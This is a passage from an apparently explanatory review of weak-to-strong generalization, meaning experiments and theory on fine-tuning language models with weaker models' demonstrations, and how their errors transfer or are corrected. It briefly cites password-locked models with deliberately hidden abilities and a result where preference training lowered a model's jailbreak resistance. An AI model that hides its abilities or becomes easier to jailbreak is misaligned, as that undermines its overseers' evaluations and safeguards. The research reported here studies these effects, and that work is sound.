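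Xu and colleagues similarly trained some base models on responses from their own chat versions, which have the same pretraining but more tuning. On Arena-Hard, the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B did better with their own chat versions than with any other teacher, including some with at least 30 times as many parameters. A teacher evidently doesn't need much more knowledge than its student to be useful. This makes it more plausible that a slightly weaker teacher could also work, but the results for Qwen2 1.5B show that not every weak teacher does.

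An untuned student's ability is usually hard to know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models whose ability they knew and had deliberately hidden. After tuning on Llama 7B's demonstrations, these models scored above Llama 7B but below their own full ability.

### Reasoning from weaker models

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so researchers can discard a weak teacher's wrong solutions. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, used this filtering to study which of two models a developer should use to write training data. They sampled solutions from the Gemma 2 base models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the larger model on either its own solutions or the smaller model's.

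The smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can write more solutions for the same money. The cost of writing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *P*. If both models write solutions of similar length, the number of solutions per problem, *S*, that the weak model can write on the strong model's budget is

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

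This comes to three solutions from the 9B model for every one from the 27B model. On the MATH set of competition-style problems, the 27B model did better when trained on the 9B model's solutions than on its own. The relative gain was 5.8% with three 9B solutions against one 27B solution, and 4.3% with 30 against ten. On easier school mathematics, the gains were between 1% and 2%.

Most of this advantage comes from quantity. With three times as many attempts, the 9B model solved 11% more of the MATH problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. When both models wrote the same number of solutions, the stronger model's were better training data. Filtering out wrong answers also mattered. Over 65% of the two models' raw solutions were wrong, and when the researchers kept them all, the 27B model's data was slightly better. In a related test without filtering,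 two smaller students learned more from five Gemini 1.5 Flash solutions per problem than from 35. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of wrong solutions in the bigger set.

On MATH, the 9B model's filtered solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning more often than the 27B model's, by 7 percentage points in the researchers' own ratings. But when a stronger model graded the trained students, those trained on the 9B model's solutions showed flawed reasoning no more often than the others. This is some evidence that students don't copy every fault in their demonstrations, at least when only a minority of the demonstrations are faulty. The study's main comparison has no prompted baseline, so it shows which data produces the better model for a given budget, but not how much either set improved the model.

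*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) does report all four scores. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters that had learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Each wrote one solution to every problem in a training set of competition-style mathematics. The students were base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The ceiling is the student's score after reinforcement learning, and the baseline is the untuned student's score with an ordinary instruction. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests and GPQA. The PGR column uses these averages and the unfiltered solutions.

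| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Untuned student | All solutions | Correct solutions only | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.5B | 21.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 0.38 |
| | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 | 0.51 |

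The 1.5B teacher was no better than the untuned 7B student and clearly worse than the two larger students. All three students still improved by 6 to 15 points when trained on its unfiltered solutions, and ended well above the teacher. When trained on only the correct solutions, the 7B student exceeded its ceiling. These results are far better than any in Xu and colleagues' tables, and they come from tests with objectively correct answers.

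Some of the improvement certainly comes from better answer formatting. The untuned 7B model scored 14.1% on GPQA, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its score is therefore a poor estimate of how it would perform with careful prompting.

Training on the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered solutions raised the 7B student's average score by about a point, but its scores rose on some tests and fell on others.

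| Test | 0.5B teacher | Untuned 7B student | After all solutions | After correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.8 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| AMC | 22.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Minerva | 9.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 36.4 |
| GPQA | 31.8 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

The student got worse on the three tests where it had been doing reasonably well and better on the two where it had scored very low. On MATH, it scored 8 points lower than it had before fine-tuning, even though its PGR of 0.41 looks like a success. Learning the format probably helped on all five tests, but where the student could already show most of its ability, copying a very weak teacher hurt more than the format helped. Removing the wrong solutions from the training data turned all three losses into gains.

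Solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful for training. The 7B student trained only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong solutions averaged 43.8%, compared with 30.7% untuned and 45.6% when trained on all the solutions. A long solution can contain many correct steps before an arithmetic error. In one example from the paper, the teacher set up a problem properly but made a numerical error. The trained student used the same structure and got the right answer in 984 tokens, while the untuned student had written only 307.

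Whether the teacher reasoned at length mattered more than its accuracy. A 32B model that had not learned to do so scored 42.5% on the AMC problems, compared with 27.5% for the 1.5B teacher. But the 7B student scored 67.2% on MATH after training on the 32B model's solutions and 71.2% after training on the 1.5B model's. Reinforcement learning had taught the small teachers to reason at length, a habit the untuned students lacked, so the students could learn from even a lower-scoring teacher.

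Chat responses usually can't be filtered against an answer key. Bansal and colleagues also tested their method on chat, training Gemma models on responses that Gemini 1.5 Flash or the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote to 5,000 instructions. For the same price, Flash could write 35 responses per instruction and Pro only one, and the models trained on Flash's responses did better on IFEval. But Flash was probably more capable than any of the models it trained, and IFEval mainly checks format. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* did use teachers smaller than their students, and tested the students on more general chat benchmarks. It found that plain training on a 3B model's answers made the students much worse, but they had already been trained to follow instructions.

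## Already tuned models trained on weaker models' responses

A base model can gain something from almost any teacher that answers requests, because it doesn't yet answer them reliably itself. A tuned model already does, usually in a good format, so it has much less to gain from a weaker model's responses but can copy their errors just as easily. The damage is also easier to measure, because a tuned model shows most of what it can do without a carefully written prompt, and its score before the extra training can therefore serve as the baseline.

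Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that the training succeeds only if the student outperforms both its teacher and the same strong model without the weak data. Burns and colleagues mostly asked whether the student outperformed its teacher.

### Learning to talk like a pirate

These researchers fine-tuned two of OpenAI's chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on answers written in the voice of a pirate. The answers came from four small models: Falcon-7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a small version of Google's Gemma. These models answered 100 general questions, under instructions to stay in character even if they didn't know the answer. The researchers never prompted the OpenAI models to sound like pirates, in training or testing, so those models could learn the tone only from the demonstrations.

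A response in a pirate's voice can be correct or incorrect, so tone and content can be scored separately. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 to 10 on both, and the researchers averaged ten gradings. They used 100-question versions of AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In a second task, the teachers answered science questions by analogy.

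Both students learned to talk like pirates, but their content scores fell well below those of the original models. On TruthfulQA, the scores fell further when the teacher's own content was worse. The analogies gave similar results.

Some examples show what went wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After training on Falcon's responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated the common myth that porcupines attack by shooting their quills. GPT-4o scored that response 8.25 for style and 3.15 for content. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 Turbo listed "conduct" and "construct". The trained version replied with a wink and a promise to come up with some, but didn't list any.

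The content score penalizes both false answers, like the porcupine one, and empty answers, like the rhyming one, because GPT-4o was told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy. Some of the drop could therefore be a matter of format, with the students copying short, thin answers. The experiment shows that the students' answers got worse, but not how many of the teachers' false beliefs the students took on.

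A smaller experiment tested training on false statements more directly. The researchers had a language model write short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, then had a model add factual errors while keeping the names. One corrupted biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a French botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. They trained the two students on these biographies and then asked for biographies of the same 52 women, which GPT-4o graded for accuracy from 0 to 10. They also asked for a short story about a person in each job and counted how many were about women.

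| Student | Training biographies | Accuracy | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 8.97 | 71% |
| | corrupted | 7.80 | 100% |
| | corrected by the student first | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | none | 8.76 | 92% |
| | corrupted | 6.81 | 100% |
| | corrected by the student first | 8.77 | 98% |

Both students learned to write about women but became less accurate, although they had gotten most of the facts right before training. The test covered the same women as the training data, so the students may have memorized the false statements. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also make more mistakes about other people. The errors were also deliberate and closer together than an ordinary weak model's mistakes.

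In a test on math problems, which have right answers, three of the small models were first trained on correct solutions and then wrote their own. The problems came from two sets, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. On MATH, the small models were right only around 5% to 10% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on any of the three models' solutions did not improve its original score on either set, and often lowered it substantially.

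Untuned Qwen2.5 students, by contrast, improved when trained on a small teacher's unfiltered solutions, but that teacher was right far more often than the demonstrations used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the students learned from it to reason at length. GPT-3.5 Turbo already wrote out its working, so it could learn little from its demonstrations to make up for their errors.

### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

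Somerstep and colleagues propose a way to keep the weak teacher's style but discard most of its content. They prompt the strong model with five of the teacher's responses as examples, followed by a new question from the training set. The strong model infers the style from the examples and answers the question itself. They repeat this for every remaining question, then fine-tune the strong model on these answers, without the examples in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the question about *The Left Handed Gun* this way, it still said "Ahoy, me hearties!" but named Paul Newman.

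The method relies on a strong model's ability to recognize a style from only a few examples, even if they contain mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that tuning directly on weak models' responses leaves an error that the method can remove.

The researchers compared the repair with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues. Bootstrapping trains GPT-3.5 Turbo on the weak model's responses, then trains GPT-4o mini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. The other method trains the student on two answers to each question, one from the weak teacher and one from the student itself. It substitutes for an extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. The researchers could not add that term because they had no access to the weights of OpenAI's models. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores on TruthfulQA, with the content score first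 and the style score second.

| Teacher | Repair | Bootstrapping | Mixing in the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, bootstrapping made the student sound most like a pirate, but its content score was about half that of the other two methods. Mixing in the student's own answers preserved the quality of its content, but the student rarely sounded like a pirate, presumably because half of its training answers did not. The repair came close to the best score on both style and content. Its advantage was less clear on AlpacaEval 2, where it scored higher than bootstrapping on content (8.08 vs. 6.14) but lower on style (6.71 vs. 8.65).

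A variant of the repair transferred more of the style. The strong model described the style of some weak responses in one sentence, then answered the questions with that sentence as an instruction. For the analogies, one description was "friendly and engaging, using relatable examples and metaphors to simplify complex concepts."

By this point, the weak teacher contributes very little. Someone who can describe the desired style, as in "talk like a pirate", can put that description in the prompt and skip the demonstrations. The repair is useful when the desired format is easier to demonstrate than to describe. Even then, it mostly trains the strong model to behave as if it always had a good prompt, so the tuned model probably can't do much better than the prompted baseline.

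The mathematics results are slightly more encouraging. With two or three weak solutions as examples, the repair raised GPT-3.5 Turbo above its original accuracy. GPT-4o mini gained little but still did better than with plain tuning.

Weak text in a prompt can be harmful. In the biography experiment, showing the student several corrupted examples backfired because the errors belittled the women's achievements, and the student's output began to do the same. The researchers therefore had it improve one biography at a time, which produced the "corrected" rows in the table above. It sometimes missed errors. In one biography, it correctly changed the subject's profession from marine biologist back to aerospace engineer, but kept the invented story that her work had saved the crew of a ship called Arctic Explorer 13.

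A weaker model's text can also lower a stronger model's accuracy when it becomes part of the answer. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model took turns writing out the reasoning for a problem, and the larger model gave the final answer. Neither had any extra training. The larger model solved 96.9% of the mathematics problems alone and 93.0% with the smaller model. That is a difference of only five of the 128 problems, but accuracy also fell slightly on a set of logic questions.

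### What imitation missed

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's tuned version of its 8-billion-parameter model, also got worse when it was trained to imitate weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took their training data from UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with responses from many models and grades from GPT-4. They removed responses from every model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, because the weaker of the two models they trained had a rating of 1103. The remaining responses came from models including Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 70B. Some of these weaker models had several times as many parameters as the models trained on their responses.

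For each prompt, they paired the highest-graded remaining response with a lower-graded one. They trained the student in two ways: ordinary imitation of the better responses, and preference training, which uses both responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Before | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
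| MATH | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered all eight scores, by an average of 7.8 points. More than half of the total loss came from AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which depend heavily on format. The student's original format was evidently better than its teachers', and training replaced it with theirs. Programming and BIG-Bench Hard scores fell by less than a point each, but MATH fell by 8.4 points and MMLU by 6.1, which is harder to attribute to layout and tone alone.

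The stronger student also lost more. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct fell from 57.8 to 54.0 on the same data, about half the loss of the 8B model. The gap between the two students narrowed from 6.1 points to 2.1, as one would expect if imitation pulls every student towards the same teachers. Geng and colleagues did not run the teachers on these tests, so how far each student fell towards its teachers' scores is unknown.

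Some of the loss might come from further tuning itself rather than from the weak teachers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50,000 of its own responses, and its average score fell by 1.2 points. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but it suggests that most of the 7.8-point loss came from imitating worse responses.

Preference training on the same weak responses slightly raised the average instead, by 0.6 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 3B, though programming scores fell in both cases. The data contained useful information about what makes one response better than another, but imitation could not use it because it left out the worse responses. It trained the student to copy the better response, even though the student could already write something better.

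Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings when a prompt asked for them. Geng and colleagues then trained it on responses with an exact number of headings.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
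| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Here "better" means more headings. The model already used about six, so training it to imitate responses with three made it worse by this measure. Training it to prefer three headings to two taught it that more is better, and it went on to put almost every word in bold. The result supports the explanation, but it also shows a danger of preference training, which can push a model far past anything in its data. A response with 81 headings would be useless to a reader.

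The researchers also tested how the teacher's strength affects imitation. The student was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that had received only supervised tuning, and the teachers were chat versions of Qwen2.5 with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Imitation improved the student only when the teacher scored higher than it did, and stronger teachers produced larger gains. The researchers saw no sign of the Larger Models' Paradox that Xu and colleagues found in small base models.

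### Why a base model might respond differently

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9% to 8.9% after imitation. This drop is a poor estimate of how much weak demonstrations would harm a base model. A base model that doesn't reliably answer requests would probably start below 8.9%, so the same final score would be an improvement. A base model also has no carefully tuned format to lose.

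It is harder to predict how the errors would carry over to a base model. Weak demonstrations might make a base model careless more easily than a tuned model, which has already learned to give careful answers. But the first few hundred examples would also teach the base model to answer at all, and that benefit could outweigh the errors. The persona, mathematics and preference experiments cannot settle this, because every student in them had already been instruction-tuned. OpenAI has not released the base models for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so outside researchers cannot run the comparison on those models.

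The repair may also work less well on a base model, because the student has to infer a style from faulty examples without copying the faults. Untuned Mistral 7B was bad at this in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Its responses were much worse with six examples that paired questions with answers to other questions than with no examples. A better base model might manage this, but that would need testing.

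### Adding a small model's change to a large one

Another method does start with an untuned strong model, and it avoids imitation altogether. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, measure how tuning changed a small model's predictions and apply the same change to a large base model:

$$p(\text{token}) \propto p_{\text{large base}}(\text{token}) \times \frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{small base}}(\text{token})}$$

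This is called emulated fine-tuning. The fraction measures how much tuning raised or lowered each token's probability in the small model. The large model's weights don't change, because the adjustment is made each time the model generates a token.

One of their examples asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but not which one. The large base model has learned the facts but might give the year of birth instead. Suppose the large model gives "1955" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and "New York" 0.1, and that tuning doubled the small model's probability for both cities and divided the year's by ten. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these changes gives 0.06 for "1955", 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "New York". After rescaling, "Paris" has a probability of about 70%, because tuning favors the cities over the year and the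 large model favors Paris over New York.

The researchers tested this on three model families, each with a small version of 7 billion parameters and a large one of 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged how helpful the responses were and counted their factual errors. On average, emulated fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models (a performance gap recovered of almost 0.7). It closed less of the gap in helpfulness. The reverse combination, which applies a large model's tuning change to a small base model, improved helpfulness more and factual accuracy less.

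This fits the idea that facts come from pretraining, and it suggests that a small model can pass on a usable format without most of its gaps in knowledge. The quality of the format still seems to depend partly on the size of the tuned model. The evidence on facts relies on GPT-4's fact-checking. GPT-4 and human raters agreed on whether a response contained an error only 61% of the time, although GPT-4 was usually right when Mitchell and colleagues examined the disagreements. The method also requires running three models at once.

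*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) uses the same idea to train the large model. The researchers take the difference between the token scores of a better and a worse small model, multiply it by a constant and add it to the large model's original scores. The combined scores serve as the teacher. The student writes its own solutions, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student was Qwen3 8B with reasoning mode off. The researchers call it a base model, but it had already been tuned. The table shows averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems and three programming tests.

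| Better and worse small models | Better model's scores (mathematics / programming) | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 / 61.5 | 17.0 / 57.6 | 51.8 / 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 / 54.8 | 17.0 / 57.6 | 23.0 / 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 14.9 / 54.8 | 17.0 / 57.6 | 18.4 / 58.7 |

The first row has the largest gain, but its 4B model was much better at mathematics than the student, so it was a weak teacher only in size. Training the student towards that model directly, without the subtraction, raised the student's mathematics score to 46.5. Adding only the change raised it to 51.8, above the 4B model's own score. On a separate test of instruction following, direct training slightly lowered the student's score, from 26.3 to 25.9, while adding the change raised it to 27.0.

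The second row is a fairer test of learning from weaker models, because both small models were worse than the student. The student still gained 6 points in mathematics, although nearly half of that came from one of the four competitions. Yu and colleagues did not report how the student would have done here if trained directly on the 4B model's responses. Some of the gain may also reflect ability the student already had, since Qwen3 8B can reason at length when its reasoning mode is on.

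*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method, which rewards a student for moving in the direction that reinforcement learning moved a small model. The method improved students that were already better than the trained small model. The researchers argue that plain imitation also transfers the small model's limited capacity.

When the stronger of two weak models is worse in some respect, a student trained to prefer its responses may learn that too. Geng and colleagues also trained their student, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, to prefer Qwen2.5 3B's responses to those of the 1.5B version. Its average on 11 ability tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, but its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, and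 the researchers suspect that the student learned this weakness. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student's resistance also fell, to 82.0, when it was trained to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to the 1B version's, and that 3B model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B one.

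## Why a strong student copies some errors and not others

The loss in instruction tuning does not reward a student for correcting its teacher. For an instruction *x*, let *q* be the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible responses and *p* the student's. Averaged over the responses that the teacher would write, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[-\log p(y\mid x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

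*H*(*q*) measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the student doesn't change it. KL(*q*‖*p*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose that when asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher answers Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. A student with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A student that answers Canberra 99% of the time and Sydney 1% has a loss of 2.77, although it is nearly always right.

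With unlimited data and enough capacity, a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, including its errors. The student can do better than the teacher only if training stops before that point, or if pretraining makes some patterns easier for the student to learn than others.

### Learning the format first

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, so tuning can be seen as the model working out which kind it should write like. Somerstep and colleagues build their theory on this idea. They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts *k*, such as an ordinary assistant or a pirate, and examples change how much weight each concept gets:

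$$P(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\; p(k \mid \text{examples})$$

A student might learn the format of the demonstrations before it learns their errors. Suppose, for example, that an assistant is ten times as likely to write each demonstration as a writer who is just continuing a document. Three demonstrations then multiply the odds that the writer is an assistant by 1,000, which is enough for the student to learn the format.

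Now suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the student is weighing two kinds of assistant, one that is 95% accurate and one that is 70% accurate. A correct demonstration is slightly more likely from the accurate assistant, so it multiplies the odds of the careless one by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. A wrong demonstration multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, or 6. On average, each demonstration adds

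$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} + 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} \approx 0.32$$

to the logarithm of the odds (0.32 nats of evidence). Three demonstrations therefore shift the odds towards the careless assistant by a factor of only about 2.6, but ten shift them by about 25. If the student starts with even odds, its expected accuracy falls from 82.5% to about 77% after three demonstrations and 71% after ten.

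A strong preference for accuracy from pretraining delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the accurate assistant, about 21 demonstrations make them even. Gradient descent doesn't use evidence this efficiently, and a real model could learn to imitate far more than two kinds of assistant, so this calculation can't be used to estimate how many demonstrations are safe. But it does illustrate how a few demonstrations can teach a format with little effect on accuracy, while thousands from the same teacher also teach its level of accuracy.

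The calculation assumes that the student can recognize the errors. If it detects only half of them, 85% of the demonstrations look correct to it, and the average evidence drops from 0.32 nats to about 0.01. Training then gives the student almost no push toward carelessness, although the student may still learn the particular false statements it failed to detect. A stronger student detects more errors, so it gets clearer evidence that it should answer like someone who makes them. This may partly explain why imitation reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about twice as much as that of the 3B model in Geng and colleagues' experiment, though the larger model also performed better to begin with.

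### Can the student fit the teacher's errors?

Somerstep and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that remains after plain tuning on weak responses. In their simplified model, each concept is a linear function of the input. The teacher uses the right concept but has some of its coefficients wrong. Tuning fits the student to the teacher's answers, with a penalty of strength *η* for moving away from the untuned model. The penalty stands for the fact that real tuning is short and may change only some of the weights. The student's expected squared error is then at least

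$$\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^2}\,W \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{(1+\eta)^2}\,U \;+\; \frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)^2}\,(1-a)(1-s)$$

*W* is the teacher's squared bias, the part of its error that no amount of data averages out. *U* is the squared bias of the untuned student, which has not yet settled on the right concept. In the last term, *a* is the weight the untuned student already gives to the right concept, and *s* measures how closely the teacher's version of the concept matches the true one. This term is never negative because both models fall short in the same direction, so combining them can't cancel their errors.

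When *η* is zero, only *W* remains, and the student adopts the concept with all of the teacher's bias, like a model that learns to talk like a pirate and also repeats the pirate's mistakes. When *η* is very large, only *U* remains, so the student keeps its knowledge but never learns the pirate's voice.

Between the extremes, the bound allows the student to outperform its teacher. If *W*, *U* and *η* are all 1, the first two terms add up to a half and the last adds at most a quarter, so the total is at most three quarters, below the teacher's 1. But the bound rules out a student that becomes arbitrarily accurate just by training on more of the same responses.

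Two theories from 2024 predict gains from plain tuning. One, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan), shows that a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Its example is a teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this teacher exactly, mistakes included, by putting all its weight on those two words. A student built on a pretrained model of sentence meaning gives similar labels to reviews with similar meanings, so to copy a wrong label it would also have to mislabel many similar reviews that the teacher got right.

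The proof assumes that inputs with wrong labels have enough neighbors with right ones, a property Lang and colleagues call expansion, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same label. They tested this on film reviews, counting paraphrases as neighbors. On negative reviews, where they measured high expansion, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, where expansion was much lower, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35% in its worst run.

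Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple inequality for the same idea:

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

Misfit is the disagreement with the teacher that remains after the student has fitted the teacher's answers as closely as it can. Suppose the set of functions the student can learn is convex and contains the truth. If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is then at most 6. This is because the student ends at the point in the set closest to the teacher, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

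The set of functions a student can learn is convex if it includes every weighted average of any two functions in the set. That holds when tuning changes only the last linear layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network. The theorem also assumes numerical answers, squared error, unlimited data and a student that can represent the true function. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used in classification. It also weakens the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

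The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible because they assume different kinds of student. Somerstep and colleagues' student can reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, since both are linear functions of the same input. Without the penalty, its misfit is zero, so Charikar and colleagues' inequality doesn't guarantee a gain either. Lang and colleagues' student assigns each input one of a few labels, and correctly labeled neighbors make the teacher's mistakes hard to fit.

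Written demonstrations are probably closer to the pessimistic case. A large model that can change all its weights can fit a false sentence about as easily as a true one. The training data may also lack similar examples with right answers to correct the error. A teacher that produces the false claim that porcupines shoot their quills will probably repeat it however the question is worded, so the answers to the paraphrases will be wrong too. Stopping training early leaves some disagreement with the teacher, but this is not misfit in Charikar and colleagues' sense, because a student that has learned nothing also disagrees with its teacher.

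### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher names Canberra 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly between five other cities. Even a student that copies these probabilities perfectly will always be right if it gives its most probable answer. This removes the random errors without adding any knowledge, since the teacher could have done the same. In the earlier example, where Sydney has a probability of 60%, a student that answers this way would always be wrong.

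Somerstep and colleagues draw the same distinction in their model. If the teacher's answers are noisy but right on average, tuning without the penalty gives an unbiased student, though it takes more data than clean answers would. More data does not correct the errors a student learns from a biased teacher. How a developer samples the demonstrations may therefore matter. Xu and colleagues had every teacher write its most probable next token at each step, so a teacher that narrowly preferred a wrong answer would have written it every time.

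The two kinds of error also appear separately in a bound from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the student's error moves from its starting value towards a floor:

$$\text{floor} = \frac{7\,\delta\, G}{\mu} + \frac{2\,\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here *δ* is the size of the training steps, *G* reflects how noisy each step is, *μ* is how strongly the loss pulls the student towards the truth, and *φ* is the teacher's systematic bias. Smaller steps reduce the part due to noise, but reducing the part due to bias requires a better teacher. In long simulations, well-pretrained students quickly outperformed the teacher and leveled off, but with further training their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

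Yao and colleagues model pretraining as a starting point near the truth and prove that a student without pretraining can fail even when trained on correct labels. They also took hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B and trained them on labels from 1-billion-parameter models to predict which chat responses people prefer. Roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints did not outperform the teacher, but later ones did. A checkpoint's pretraining loss was a worse predictor of success than how well a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in its activations. However, these students trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, which makes it much harder to copy a teacher's errors than full tuning on text does.

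*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies another model of learning from a teacher's scores and proves that pretraining lets a student learn the teacher's task from fewer examples while keeping its other abilities. But the guaranteed bound on the student's error on that task does not go below the teacher's own error, so the result explains efficient learning better than it explains how a student could surpass its teacher.

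Whether an error is systematic depends on what patterns the student can detect. Wrong dates for a hundred battles are unrelated facts, and a model must memorize each one separately. A habit of answering without checking appears in all hundred demonstrations, so it is much easier to learn and applies to new questions. Arithmetic slips in long solutions are more like the wrong dates. This may be why Qwen2.5 Math 7B improved even when it trained only on solutions with wrong answers. The slips varied from problem to problem, but every solution used the same step-by-step method.

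### Errors that teacher and student share

A student is poorly placed to correct a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters, using a score for how similar two models' mistakes are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

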